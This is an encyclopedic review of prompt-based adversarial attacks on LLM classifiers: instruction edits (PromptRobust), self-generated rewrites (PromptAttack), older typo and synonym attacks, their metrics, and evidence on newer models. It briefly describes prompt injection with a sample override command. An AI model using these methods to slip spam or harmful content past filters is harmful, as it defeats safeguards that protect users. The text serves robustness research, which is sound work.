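# Prompt-based adversarial attacks on large language model classifiers and how well they work

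## How a language model classifies text and how attacks on it are measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives, called the prompt. Developers can use an LLM as a classifier by writing a prompt that states a task and a set of labels, followed by the text to classify. The model then responds with one of the labels. These classifiers sort messages into spam and not spam, flag hateful or toxic comments, and label news statements as true or false, usually without training for the particular task.

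An adversarial attack changes a classifier's input so that the classifier mislabels it, although a careful reader would still label it correctly. For example, a spammer might reword a message until it passes a filter. An LLM classifier receives its instructions and the material to be classified together as text, so an attacker with no access to the model's internals can still try to change its answer by altering that text. Published estimates of how well this works range from almost no effect to the loss of most correct answers, partly because attacks and models differ and partly because researchers chose to count different things.

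### From a film review to a label

Most readers would call this sentence from a film review negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." To have an LLM classify it, a developer puts an instruction in front of it. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses instructions such as "Analyze the tone of this statement and respond with either 'positive' or 'negative'." The model receives the instruction and the review sentence (the sample) as a single string and continues it, ideally with the word "negative". A program then maps that word to a label.

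The developer may also put worked examples between the instruction and the sample. These show the model what an answer looks like without changing its weights. Researchers call a prompt with worked examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot. The input is [P, x] for zero-shot and [P, E, x] for few-shot, where P is the instruction, E the examples and x the sample. Zhu and colleagues drew three examples at random from each task's training data. Those for film reviews included "contains no wit, only labored gags", labeled negative, and a line about a film that "loves its characters", labeled positive.

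The last step, from word to label, also affects measured accuracy. Zhu and colleagues score a classification as 1 if the answer matches the correct label and 0 otherwise, so an unusable reply scores the same as a wrong one. A damaged instruction can therefore lower accuracy just by changing the form of the model's reply, even if it doesn't change how the model interprets the film review.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies typed decision models, a newer kind of model that takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of generating words. These models cannot give a malformed reply, but the probabilities give an attacker more information than a label alone. For example, an attacker can see the probability of "negative" fall from 0.9 to 0.6 even when the label stays the same.

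### Three things called a prompt-based attack

An attacker can alter the instruction. Zhu and colleagues leave the review unchanged and edit the words that state the task, by introducing a typo, substituting a near-synonym, or adding a stray phrase such as "and true is true" at the end. Because every sample uses the same instruction, one bad edit can cause thousands of misclassifications. The developer normally writes the instruction, so an outsider can seldom change it. Zhu and colleagues therefore present their altered instructions more as imitations of ordinary users' mistakes than as the work of an attacker.

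An attacker can instead leave the instruction alone and prompt an LLM to rewrite the sample. In *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) give the attacker model a sample with its correct label and ask for a new sentence that keeps the meaning but would receive a different label. They also add one editing rule, such as replacing at most two words with synonyms. The attacker model may be the same as the target model. In one example, a film review complains that a film about a dog-sled race "just felt like" it lasted for days. Changing this to "just simply felt like" changed the answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from negative to positive. This attack uses a prompt to produce the altered text, while the classifier receives an ordinary instruction and an ordinary-looking review.

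The attacker can also keep the sample and add text to it. Hu and colleagues distinguish added text that argues for an answer from added text that commands one. For the review above, an argument might be that critics say "estranged from reality" of fantasy films they admire, so this reviewer was pleased. A command might be to disregard the task and answer "positive". Such a command is usually called prompt injection. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction for LLMs that grade other models' answers, between "instructive" attacks, which inject a direct command, and "content" attacks, which shift the verdict through what the text contains. A filter that looks for instructions inside the sample may catch a command, but it has nothing to detect in a bad argument, which contains no instruction. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues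 (2025) point out in *From Insight to Exploit* that an attacker who injects an answer needs to know exactly what the classifier was asked, whereas a reworded sample might mislead it under any wording of the task.

These kinds of attack partly overlap. Rewriting attacks are not the only ones that use an attacker model, since an LLM also writes most of the added arguments and commands in the benchmark by Hu and colleagues. Rewriting attacks change the original words, while attacks that add text leave them in place.

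### The attack as a search

All of these attacks have the same mathematical form. The attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the model's error as large as possible. For a single sample x with correct label y, the objective that Zhu and colleagues give becomes, with the instruction written in:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(f(P,\, x+\delta),\; y\big)$$

Here f is the target model, δ (delta) is the perturbation, Δ is the set of permitted perturbations, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from y. The plus sign stands for whatever the edit does to the text, such as a swapped letter or an extra sentence. For an attack on the instruction, a single perturbation has to serve a whole dataset D:

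$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L\big(f(P+\delta,\, x),\; y\big)$$

Because this objective is a total, a good solution may make many correct classifications wrong while correcting a few others. When this happens, two of the measures described below give different results.

Most of the difficulty comes from Δ. Hu and colleagues state two of its conditions separately. The change must be label-preserving, meaning that a careful person would still give the original answer, and the attacker may send the model only a limited number of queries. In their benchmark, the limit ranges from 64 to 1,024 queries per question, depending on the method. No search program can fully check whether a change is label-preserving while it runs, and how researchers check this afterwards affects the results a good deal.

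A numerical loss shows the attacker whether an edit has moved the model closer to a wrong answer, even if the label hasn't changed. For a question with several options, Hu and colleagues take the highest probability of any wrong option and subtract the probability of the right one. Suppose the model gives the film review's correct label, "negative", a probability of 0.8 and "positive" 0.2. The loss is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A rewording that changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45 has a loss of −0.1. The label is still right, but the reworded review is a better starting point for further edits, because the label becomes wrong once the loss rises above zero. In each round of their main search, an LLM proposes 24 candidate edits after seeing the earlier candidates and their losses. An attack that uses the target model's answers in this way is called adaptive.

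Sultana and colleagues assume a less informed attacker, who sees only the label. The loss then has only two values, success and failure, so the attacker can't tell which failed attempts came close. Their more elaborate attack therefore asks another LLM why the classifier probably chose its label and targets that reason in the next rewrite, for up to eight rounds.

Adversarial changes are harder to search for in text than in images. An attacker can shift every pixel of a picture by an invisible amount, but there is no intermediate step between "contrived" and "engineered". An attacker with access to the model's weights can calculate which replacement looks most promising (a gradient-based search). Otherwise, the attacker has to propose whole words or sentences and try them out. Attacks on the instruction take even more computation, because every trial means classifying many samples again.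 Zhu and colleagues report that producing one altered instruction took about a hundred passes through the dataset on average.

### The older character and word edits

Many of the edits in this literature come from four methods published between 2018 and 2020. They targeted smaller neural networks, each trained on labelled examples of a single task. Zhu and colleagues later used all four to attack the instructions given to LLMs, and Xu and colleagues based several of their own editing rules on them. All four methods find the words on which the classification depends and alter only those. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) note in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that the software framework TextAttack generalised this approach by describing any such attack as a kind of edit combined with a search procedure.

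*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepWordBug, which misspells the words that most affect a classifier's output. It estimates a word's importance by, for instance, replacing it with an "unknown" marker and measuring how much the model's score changes. It then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts a character in the most important words. For example, "this film has a special place in my heart" becomes "this film has a special place in my herat". The attack cut accuracy by 68% on average for a network that read whole words and by 48% for one that read characters. Many classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated every unlisted word as the same unknown item, so a single typo removed all information about which word it was. Today's LLMs break unfamiliar words into smaller pieces,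 which preserves some of that information and gives some reason to expect typos to be less effective now.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses five letter and word edits, shown here on "foolish": adding a space inside the word ("f oolish"), removing a letter ("folish"), swapping two letters ("fooilsh"), substituting a look-alike character ("fo0lish"), or substituting a word of similar meaning ("silly"). The program tries all five on each important word and keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label.

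TextFooler replaces whole words with synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, rank words by how much the prediction changes when they delete each one. For a chosen word they gather up to 50 near-synonyms, then discard those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, according to an automatic similarity score. In the film review quoted earlier, they fooled a network trained to classify reviews by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Against BERT, a Google language model that they had trained on film reviews, the method cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Most of this drop came from the choice of which words to replace, since accuracy fell only to 68.3% when they replaced the same share of words but chose them at random.

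TextFooler chooses replacements from synonym lists that take no account of the surrounding sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second copy of BERT, trained to predict words from their context, to propose them. In one film review "story" became "plot", and in another "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it". The second change was enough to turn a positive label negative, but it also shows that a replacement can be grammatical and still sound unnatural.

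The versions of all four methods that don't need the model's weights use the confidence score returned with the target's label to guide the attack. They have much less information to work with if a service returns only the label.

### Accuracy drop, performance drop rate and attack success rate

Researchers report the damage in three main ways. Let A₀ be the accuracy on unaltered input (clean accuracy) and A₁ the accuracy under attack. The accuracy drop is the difference, in percentage points:

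$$\text{accuracy drop} = A_0 - A_1$$

The performance drop rate (PDR), which Zhu and colleagues introduced to compare tasks and models with different starting points, divides that difference by the clean accuracy:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0} = 1 - \frac{A_1}{A_0}$$

The attack success rate (ASR), in the form that Xu and colleagues use, looks only at the samples that the model classified correctly before the attack:

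$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{originally correct samples that the attack makes wrong}}{\text{originally correct samples}}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 reviews and gets 900 right. An attack causes it to mislabel 250 of those 900, but also happens to correct 70 of the 100 it had wrong.

| | Right under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 650 | 250 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 70 | 30 | 100 |
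| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, a drop of 18 points. The PDR is 18/90, or 20%, and the ASR is 250/900, or 27.8%. The largest of these figures is about 1.5 times the smallest, even though all three describe the same attack on the same model.

PDR and ASR both divide by the 900 originally correct answers, but PDR first subtracts the 70 accidental repairs from the 250 errors, so the two differ by 70/900, or 7.8 points. If an attacker leaves alone every sample that the model already gets wrong, there are no repairs and the two measures are equal. This means some older success rates can be read as PDRs. Jin and colleagues describe their success rate as wrong predictions divided by all adversarial examples, but they appear to have divided the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy. On one task, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, a loss of 95.8% of the originally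 correct answers, which matches the success rate they report. Dividing all wrong answers by all samples would have given 96.5%.

An 18-point drop in accuracy is a PDR of 20% for a model that starts at 90% and 30% for one that starts at 60%, so weaker classifiers look more fragile for the same number of lost correct answers. With two equally common labels, an attack that reduced a 90% classifier to random guessing would have a PDR of only 44%, and a PDR well above that means the model is giving reversed or unusable answers. The PDR can also be negative. Zhu and colleagues found an average of −0.03 for OpenAI's GPT-4 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the altered instructions worked slightly better than the originals.

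The ASR cannot go below zero, so random changes in a model's answers inflate it. Such changes turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. They partly cancel in an accuracy figure, but the ASR counts only the right answers that turn wrong. Hu and colleagues measure this noise by sending each unaltered request again, and find that 0.17% of correct decisions flip. *VisualJevBench* (2026), a benchmark for typed decision models that read images, uses their definition of ASR and reports flip rates on benign input of under 2% for three types of question and under 5% for a fourth. An ASR of 3% would therefore be well above the noise in the first benchmark, but might be only noise in the second.

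A PDR of 20% in one paper and an ASR of 27.8% in another may describe the same result, but converting one into the other requires the number of wrong answers that the attack accidentally corrected. Even rates calculated with the same formula may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that are not comparable or do not measure what they are supposed to. Their running example is jailbreaking, where an attacker tries to get forbidden output from a chatbot. Classification has a definite right answer, which makes success easier to judge, but the same problem arises when two studies permit different edits or a different number of attempts.

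The number of attempts per sample can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of formula. Xu and colleagues tested nine editing rules on GPT-3.5. Used singly, the rules had average success rates between 3.2% and 14.6%. When the researchers tried all nine on each sample and counted a success if any one of them worked, the rate was 42.5%. The individual edits were no stronger, but a sample counted as a success even if eight of the nine failed on it. If the rules had succeeded independently of one another, the combined rate would have been about 60%, so the lower figure suggests that they often worked on the same samples. Sultana and colleagues found a similar overlap between their attacks and concluded that some texts are easier to attack than others, whatever the method.

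Adaptive search also succeeds more often with repeated attempts, and it can use feedback from earlier ones. On a subset of their questions, Hu and colleagues flipped 13.1% of decisions with a single proposed edit and 43.2% with the full search. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, average the PDR over seven attack methods, so the weak methods lower the figure.

Whether to report an attack's best attempt or its typical one depends on the attacker. A spammer who can repeatedly test messages against the filter needs only one to get through, so a single-attempt figure greatly understates the risk. The typical attempt is the better measure for someone who files one insurance claim and never sees the classifier's decision. To measure a model's robustness in general, Tamber and colleagues favor allowing the attacker more tries. They tested models that score texts, with up to 512 rounds of editing per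 text, and found that models could look misleadingly robust when the attacker had fewer tries.

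## The view that small changes to the instruction mislead LLM classifiers

In 2023, researchers argued that small changes to the wording of an instruction can make an LLM classifier much less accurate. Zhu and colleagues made the fullest case, using a benchmark they first called PromptBench and later PromptRobust. Other papers use both names. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their figures are out of date, but researchers still reuse their instructions and attacks.

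### Why one altered instruction can spoil every sample

All samples in a dataset share one instruction (872 samples in the film-review dataset that Zhu and colleagues used), so an edit that obscures the task or the answer format can make the model fail on all of them for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues compare such an edit to a universal perturbation in image recognition, a single pattern that causes errors when an attacker adds it to many different pictures.

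Because an altered instruction affects every sample, the harm it does also varies more. Errors from altered samples are mostly independent, so they average out over a dataset. An altered instruction is more likely either to leave the task clear and do little harm, or to obscure it and make most of the answers wrong.

In *COVER*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported even higher success rates on older and smaller models. They attacked three BERT-family models, which classified a text by filling the blank in a template such as "The sentiment is ___". Their program misspells, reorders or adds words in the template, and first tries the two altered templates that have worked most often on earlier samples. Over eight datasets, the average ASR was 96% for BERT-base, 94.1% for RoBERTa-base and 75.3% for RoBERTa-large.

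These rates overstate what harmless edits can do. Two of the ten rules add words with a meaning of their own, and the program applies both before it tries anything else. The result looks roughly like "sad The sentiment is little ___ sad", and a person might fill that blank differently too. The program may also use a different template for each sample, so the 96% rate does not measure the damage from any single template.

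### The PromptRobust experiment

Zhu and colleagues prepared 20 instructions for each of 13 datasets. Half stated the task directly and half gave the model a role, such as a sentiment analysis tool. They tried both types with and without three worked examples, then attacked the three most accurate instructions in each of the four resulting groups. Seven attacks on 12 instructions, for five models and 13 datasets, would have produced 5,460 altered instructions. They excluded Vicuna and Llama 2 from four datasets on which the two models gave meaningless output, which reduced the total to 4,788.

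Eight of the datasets are ordinary classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, checking grammar, or deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A ninth consists of multiple-choice questions. The other four test reading comprehension, translation and mathematics, so the overall averages include tasks other than classification.

The attacks work at four levels. At the character level, DeepWordBug and TextBugger misspell words, and at the word level, TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace them. At the sentence level, StressTest adds irrelevant phrases such as "and false is not true" to the end of the instruction, while CheckList adds a random string of ten letters and digits. The semantic attack imitates the phrasing of people from other countries by translating instructions written in six languages, including Chinese and Arabic, into English with Google's translator.

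The table gives the average PDR, in percent, for each attack and for four of the six models. Vicuna is a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, trained further on conversations shared by users.

| Attack | All models | Vicuna | Llama 2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (word) | 33 | 84 | 74 | 34 | 27 |
| TextFooler (word) | 31 | 80 | 68 | 32 | 18 |
| Translation (semantic) | 22 | 74 | 66 | 26 | 3 |
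| TextBugger (character) | 21 | 81 | 67 | 14 | 3 |
| DeepWordBug (character) | 17 | 69 | 41 | 8 | 2 |
| CheckList (sentence) | 12 | 64 | 34 | 7 | −2 |
| StressTest (sentence) | 11 | 29 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| All seven attacks | – | 69 | 51 | 18 | 8 |

Replacing words did the most damage. It caused nearly all of the damage to GPT-4, for which the other five attacks averaged about 2%. Typos and irrelevant endings had little effect on GPT-4 even in 2023. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) found a similar order in models that write programs, where word-level changes did the most harm and sentence-level changes the least.

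The size of the word-level effect is less certain than the ranking. Zhu and colleagues put it at 39% in their introduction but 33% in their results, which is the average for BERT-Attack alone. The two word-level attacks average 39% over the eight ordinary classification tasks, but they describe that figure as covering all tasks. The published averages are also lower than the plain means of the 13 dataset figures. For TextBugger, the published average is 21% and the plain mean is 26%. These inconsistencies don't change the conclusion, but differences of a few points between attacks mean little.

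### How much the averages can support

The standard deviations are about as large as the averages, and sometimes larger. BERT-Attack has a mean PDR of 33% and a standard deviation of 34 points. The mean is 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4, with standard deviations of 26 and 21 points. These deviations measure variation across instructions, attacks, models and datasets, not the margin of error on the mean. A typical altered instruction may therefore do much less harm than the average suggests, while a few do a great deal.

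The two most fragile models were also poor classifiers before any attack. With unaltered instructions, Vicuna averaged only 21% accuracy on film reviews, where random guessing would score about 50%, so it must often have failed to give a usable label. Its PDR of 83% on that task is a loss of about 18 points. ChatGPT started at 93% and had a PDR of 17%, a loss of about 16 points. The comparison is rough, because Zhu and colleagues attacked only the best instructions, on which Vicuna may have started higher. Still, most of the apparent gap between the two models on this task comes from dividing Vicuna's loss by its very low starting accuracy.

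Llama 2 shows the same problem within one model. Before the attack, it scored 90% on film reviews, where its performance drop rate (PDR) was 24%, and 49% on one test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, where its PDR was 84%. Attacks easily disrupt a classifier that can barely do a task, but few developers would deploy one.

Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with the altered instructions they had found by attacking ChatGPT. They acknowledge that GPT-4's low figure of 8% may reflect how poorly such instructions transfer. GPT-4 also did worse than ChatGPT on film reviews, with a PDR of 24% against 17%.

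Some altered instructions no longer stated the same task. Five volunteers compared 100 of them with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable. They rejected, for example, "read the standard excerpt and pause between 'positive' and 'negative'", followed by "to describe its thoughtful". When the researchers excluded unacceptable instructions, the mean PDR over the eight classification tasks fell from 40% to 33% for BERT-Attack and from 38% to 32% for TextFooler. So about a sixth of the performance drop from these word-level attacks came from instructions that people would also have found wrong.

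The largest drops in accuracy came when Zhu and colleagues combined altered instructions with altered samples from AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial examples made against earlier models. GPT-4's mean accuracy over five tasks was 81.5% on clean input and 66.9% when only the samples were altered. It fell to 10.7% when TextFooler was also used to alter the instruction, but only to 64.3% when DeepWordBug was used instead to add typos to the instruction.

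BERT-Attack's altered instructions cut GPT-4's accuracy on film reviews to zero, far below random guessing, so GPT-4 must have reversed its labels or given unusable answers. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same attack lowered accuracy only from 74.1% to 71.6%, while TextFooler lowered it to zero. These results fit the idea that an altered instruction either breaks the task or leaves it mostly intact.

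### Worked examples and transfer

Adding three worked examples made instructions more robust, lowering the average PDR from 33–34% to 21%. The benefit was large for recognising duplicate questions, where the PDR of task-oriented instructions fell from 43% to 16%, but absent on a small inference dataset (36% without examples and 37% with them). The examples probably help because they show both the task and the permitted answers, so the model can recover much of the information lost from a damaged instruction.

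*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with newer models. It compared ten wordings of each prompt on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and found that two examples per label improved results more consistently than any other remedy tried. Examples can also introduce a weakness. Work from 2022, described in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), found that changing only the order of the examples could change accuracy greatly, and that the best order for one model often wasn't the best for another.

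Altered instructions transferred poorly from one model to another. Zhu and colleagues took the most damaging ones found against each source model and tried them on others. Instructions that BERT-Attack had altered to mislead ChatGPT had a performance drop rate (PDR) of 5% on Google's Flan-T5-large and 8% on its larger UL2. Instructions transferred to ChatGPT had higher PDRs, at 18% from Flan-T5-large and 15% from UL2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore use a small open model to prepare attacks on a closed one. However, the 18% figure had a standard deviation of 32 points, so an attacker could not rely on any particular instruction to work.

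Some transferred instructions improved the target's accuracy. When BERT-Attack's instructions were transferred from Flan-T5-large to Vicuna, the average PDR was −139%, so accuracy more than doubled. This was possible only because Vicuna's initial accuracy was so low. By comparison, BERT-Attack's PDR of 27% on GPT-4 is a large transfer effect. PromptRobust therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 resisted transferred instructions better than the smaller models did.

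### Why the altered instructions cause errors

Zhu and colleagues attribute the errors to a shift of attention. They argue that the model focuses on the revealing words in a review, such as "lazy" or "awful", when the instruction is clean, but shifts towards the altered words when it is not. In their examples, the typo "Qetermine" draws attention away from "awful", and a random string reduces attention to "good".

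Their scores are not the attention weights that an LLM computes internally. The main method measures how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in each word. For word j, let g_j be the gradient of the loss with respect to that word. The score is

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert g_j\rVert - \min_i \lVert g_i\rVert}{\max_i \lVert g_i\rVert - \min_i \lVert g_i\rVert}$$

where the minimum and maximum run over all words in the input. A second method deletes each word in turn, records the change in the loss and rescales the results in the same way. Zhu and colleagues found that the two gave similar pictures.

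Such a score shows which words the output is most sensitive to within one input. Because the rescaling always gives the top word a 1 and the bottom word a 0, comparing scores from before and after an attack can't show that the model has come to rely more on those words. For example, if "awful" has the same raw score in two prompts, but the second contains a typo that scores ten times as high, "awful" will look unimportant in the second prompt after rescaling, even though its influence hasn't changed.

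The method of attack also makes this result likely, since TextFooler and similar programs are designed to change the words that most affect the output. Zhu and colleagues also show cases in which an added phrase improved the answer, which they attribute to the model focusing more on the right words. Because this explanation is fitted to both outcomes after the fact, it does not predict which edits will do harm. Testing it would require restoring the original emphasis inside the model and checking whether the correct answer returned.

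Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation that they could test by intervening. They studied harmless changes, such as typos, invisible characters and different layouts, in prompts for Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. One might expect the effects of many random changes on a model's internal values to cancel out. For a large share of these values they don't. If M(x) is one such value for the prompt x, and δ is a random change, the average shift is

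$$\text{shift}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[M(x+\delta) - M(x)\big]$$

Suppose a model rates a review by subtracting its score for "negative" from its score for "positive", and typos lower the result by 0.4 on average. A mildly positive review with a result of 0.3 will then usually be classified as negative, whichever letters the typos affect. Adding a constant to the result can restore the positive label. Zhou and colleagues found that a suitable constant improved accuracy on altered prompts in some tasks, which is more direct evidence than a picture of influential words.

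Their theory also allows for cases where the shift does no harm or even helps, and they observed both. They kept only tasks where accuracy on clean prompts was at least 70% and harmless changes had lowered performance by more than 1%, so their experiments do not show how common the problem is. They also used random changes, whereas an attacker looks for unusually harmful ones, which an average shift may not explain.

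### Which parts of a prompt are fragile

If altering an instruction misleads a classifier by obscuring the task, edits to the words that state the task should do the most harm. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with PromptAnatomy, a system that splits prompts into a role, a directive (the statement of the task), additional information, an output format and examples. They altered one part at a time for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. They conclude that the directive and the additional information are the most fragile parts, and the role and output format the least.

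Their success rate includes every wrong output, even answers that the model would have got wrong anyway. The control group gives a rough baseline. GPT-4o's percentages of wrong outputs when deciding whether an answer replies to a medical question were as follows.

| Edit | In the directive | In the role | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special characters inserted | 56.0 | 46.0 | 44.0 |
| Synonyms substituted | 52.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
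| Words deleted | 59.5 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| Sentence rewritten | 50.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Whole part deleted | 77.5 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

Compared with the control group, inserting special characters into the directive added 12 points of error, while rewriting a sentence added only 1.5. Changing the role added almost none. Deleting the directive, which leaves the model without a task, added the most. In the sample prompt that Zheng and colleagues print for this dataset, the directive also contains the medical question and answer to be judged, so some of the error from altering the directive may come from damage to the sample.

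The final set of attacks is harsher still, containing only the 20% of altered prompts with the greatest increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. This filter selects the least natural prompts, although Zheng and colleagues present it as a check on plausibility.

### Harmless formatting and the evidence from newer models

Even changes not meant as attacks can alter a classifier's answers. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, found that asking for the answer in a format such as JSON or XML changed many of the labels that models assigned. He and colleagues (2024) compared prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML, and formatting alone changed performance by as much as 40%, according to *Promptception* (2025). *PromptResponse* (2026) notes that the effect was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. However, Seleznyov,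 Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, describe LLMs as highly sensitive to such details. They compared remedies on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and 52 tasks.

Two later studies trace much of this sensitivity to how researchers write and score their prompts. Pecher and colleagues point out that many experiments use minimal prompts, which don't explain the task and, in ordinary text classification, don't name the labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across wordings of such prompts, but by only 2 to 3% when the prompts gave clear instructions. With minimal prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave the label words probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so small that a change in wording can easily change which label is chosen. Full instructions did not help on every dataset, and on one news dataset they did worse than minimal prompts.

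*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) concludes that the variation in accuracy across paraphrased prompts was an artifact of evaluation. Accuracy varied much less when another LLM, rather than a rigid rule, judged the answers. The standard deviation was only about one to two points, even for the 2023 models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Scoring probably explains part of the PromptRobust results too, since some altered instructions there led to replies such as "None of the above choices". A program that cannot read a reply still loses the classification, but a better parser or a restricted set of answers can prevent this.

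Neither study settles how much a deliberate search for small changes can mislead a classifier. Pecher and colleagues reworded whole prompts, without choosing the paraphrases to cause errors, and left small edits for later work. PromptRobust started with instructions that named the task and the labels clearly, so its word-level attacks may work partly by removing that clarity, as when TextFooler turns "calculate the answer" into "calculate the address".

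In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) searched for the most damaging edits to six PromptBench instructions for each of three classification tasks, leaving the label words unchanged. The average performance drop rate (PDR) was 19% for Llama 3 8B and 6% for Flan-T5-large. Across both models, it was 17% for TextFooler and 8% for DeepWordBug. Llama 2 had an average PDR of about 55% under the same two attacks in PromptRobust, although that figure includes tasks it could barely do. The drop for Llama 3, a newer model, is much smaller but still large enough to matter to anyone running a classifier.

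The old attacks seem to be much less effective against stronger models. Zheng and colleagues ran PromptRobust's attacks on their medical question task, and the best of them produced error rates of 44.4% for GPT-4o and 47.3% for Claude 3.7. The control prompts produced error rates of 43.0 to 52.5% for GPT-4o and 52.0 to 59.0% for Claude 3.7. If the control group is a fair baseline, the 2023 attacks had no visible effect on either model. The 2023 findings hold in a milder form for small open models, but look doubtful for large commercial ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are no longer current, however, and this comparison covers a single classification task on which both models made many errors without any attack.

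A model can also correct some of these changes itself. Agrawal and colleagues asked each model to correct the altered instruction before using it, repeating this up to five times. The PDR for DeepWordBug fell from 7.7% to 1.5%, but the PDR for TextFooler fell only from 17.4% to 12.5%. A misspelled word usually contains enough of the original for the model to restore it, but a substituted word is spelled correctly, so the model has to infer from the rest of the instruction that the word is wrong and what it replaced.

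## The view that a model can be prompted to write inputs that fool it

In October 2023, Xu and colleagues published PromptAttack, an attack that an outsider can use without changing the classifier's instruction. They had the same LLM rewrite each text and then classify the result. On average, GPT-3.5 got 48.3% of the texts it had classified correctly wrong after the rewrite, and 75.2% for film reviews. The main figures are the same in the preprint and the 2024 ICLR version, but they apply to the models of that time. In 2025, Sultana and colleagues found that the attack hardly ever worked on GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B.

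### Why a fixed test set looked too weak

Many earlier tests of LLMs used stored examples such as those in AdvGLUE, which came from attacks on BERT-family models. A stored example fools a new model only if that model shares the old one's mistake. Suppose BERT treats "engineered" as a mild compliment, so an attacker can get negative reviews labeled positive by adding the word. An LLM trained on far more text may interpret the word correctly and label all these reviews as negative. The LLM may be hard to fool, or it may have other weaknesses that the stored examples don't test. An attack that generates new text for each target model should find those weaknesses and succeed more often.

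The older search programs could in principle find inputs that fool a large commercial model, but they would have needed too much computation. Xu and colleagues estimate that AdvGLUE's methods need about 50 seconds and 16 gigabytes of graphics memory per sample. PromptAttack takes about two seconds and runs entirely through the target's public interface.

A model could write a text that it later misclassifies, because it has the correct label when it writes the text but not when it classifies the text from a fresh prompt.

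GPT-4 showed the same weakness in question answering. In *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023) had it edit passages to mislead GPT-3.5, for example by adding a sentence that answers a similar but different question. They discarded passages in which the right answer had changed, then gave the rest to GPT-4. On one dataset, the share of its replies containing the right answer fell from about 96% to 76%. The share was 86% when GPT-4 had only extended and rephrased the passages, without a known weakness to target. So about half of the drop came from the targeting and half from the editing itself.

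### One film review through the procedure

One review in the PromptAttack paper complains that "the only excitement comes when the credits finally roll" and the audience can leave. Its correct label is negative. The request to GPT-3.5 has three parts:

- The original input gives the review and its correct label.
- The attack objective asks for a new sentence that keeps the meaning but "should be classified as positive".
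- The attack guidance supplies one editing rule, here to add at most two characters to the end, and tells the model to return only the new sentence.

GPT-3.5 added ":)" to the end of the review. It labeled the original negative and the version with the smiley positive when given an ordinary instruction in a separate prompt.

The attack uses nine editing rules. Three concern characters: misspell up to two words, change up to two letters, or add up to two characters at the end. Three concern words: replace up to two with synonyms, delete up to two unnecessary ones, or insert up to two neutral ones. The last three apply to the whole sentence: add a meaningless handle such as "@fasuv3", paraphrase, or change the syntax. If a task has more than two labels, the attack can aim for any wrong one. If a sample has two texts, such as a pair of questions, the attack alters only one.

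The attacker asks the model for a sentence with the same meaning and the opposite label, without telling it to cause a mistake. To a competent reader, very few such sentences exist. The model can satisfy the request with a misleading but harmless change, like the smiley, or simply write a more positive review.

Xu and colleagues try to remove rewrites that change the meaning with what they call a fidelity filter. Let x be the original sample and x̃ the rewritten one. In an equivalent form, the filter is

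$$g(x,\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} \tilde{x} & \text{if } h_{\text{word}}(x,\tilde{x}) \le \tau_1 \text{ and } h_{\text{bert}}(x,\tilde{x}) \ge \tau_2 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

h_word is the share of words the edit changed, and h_bert is BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. When a rewrite fails either test, the filter restores the original, so the attack normally counts as a failure.

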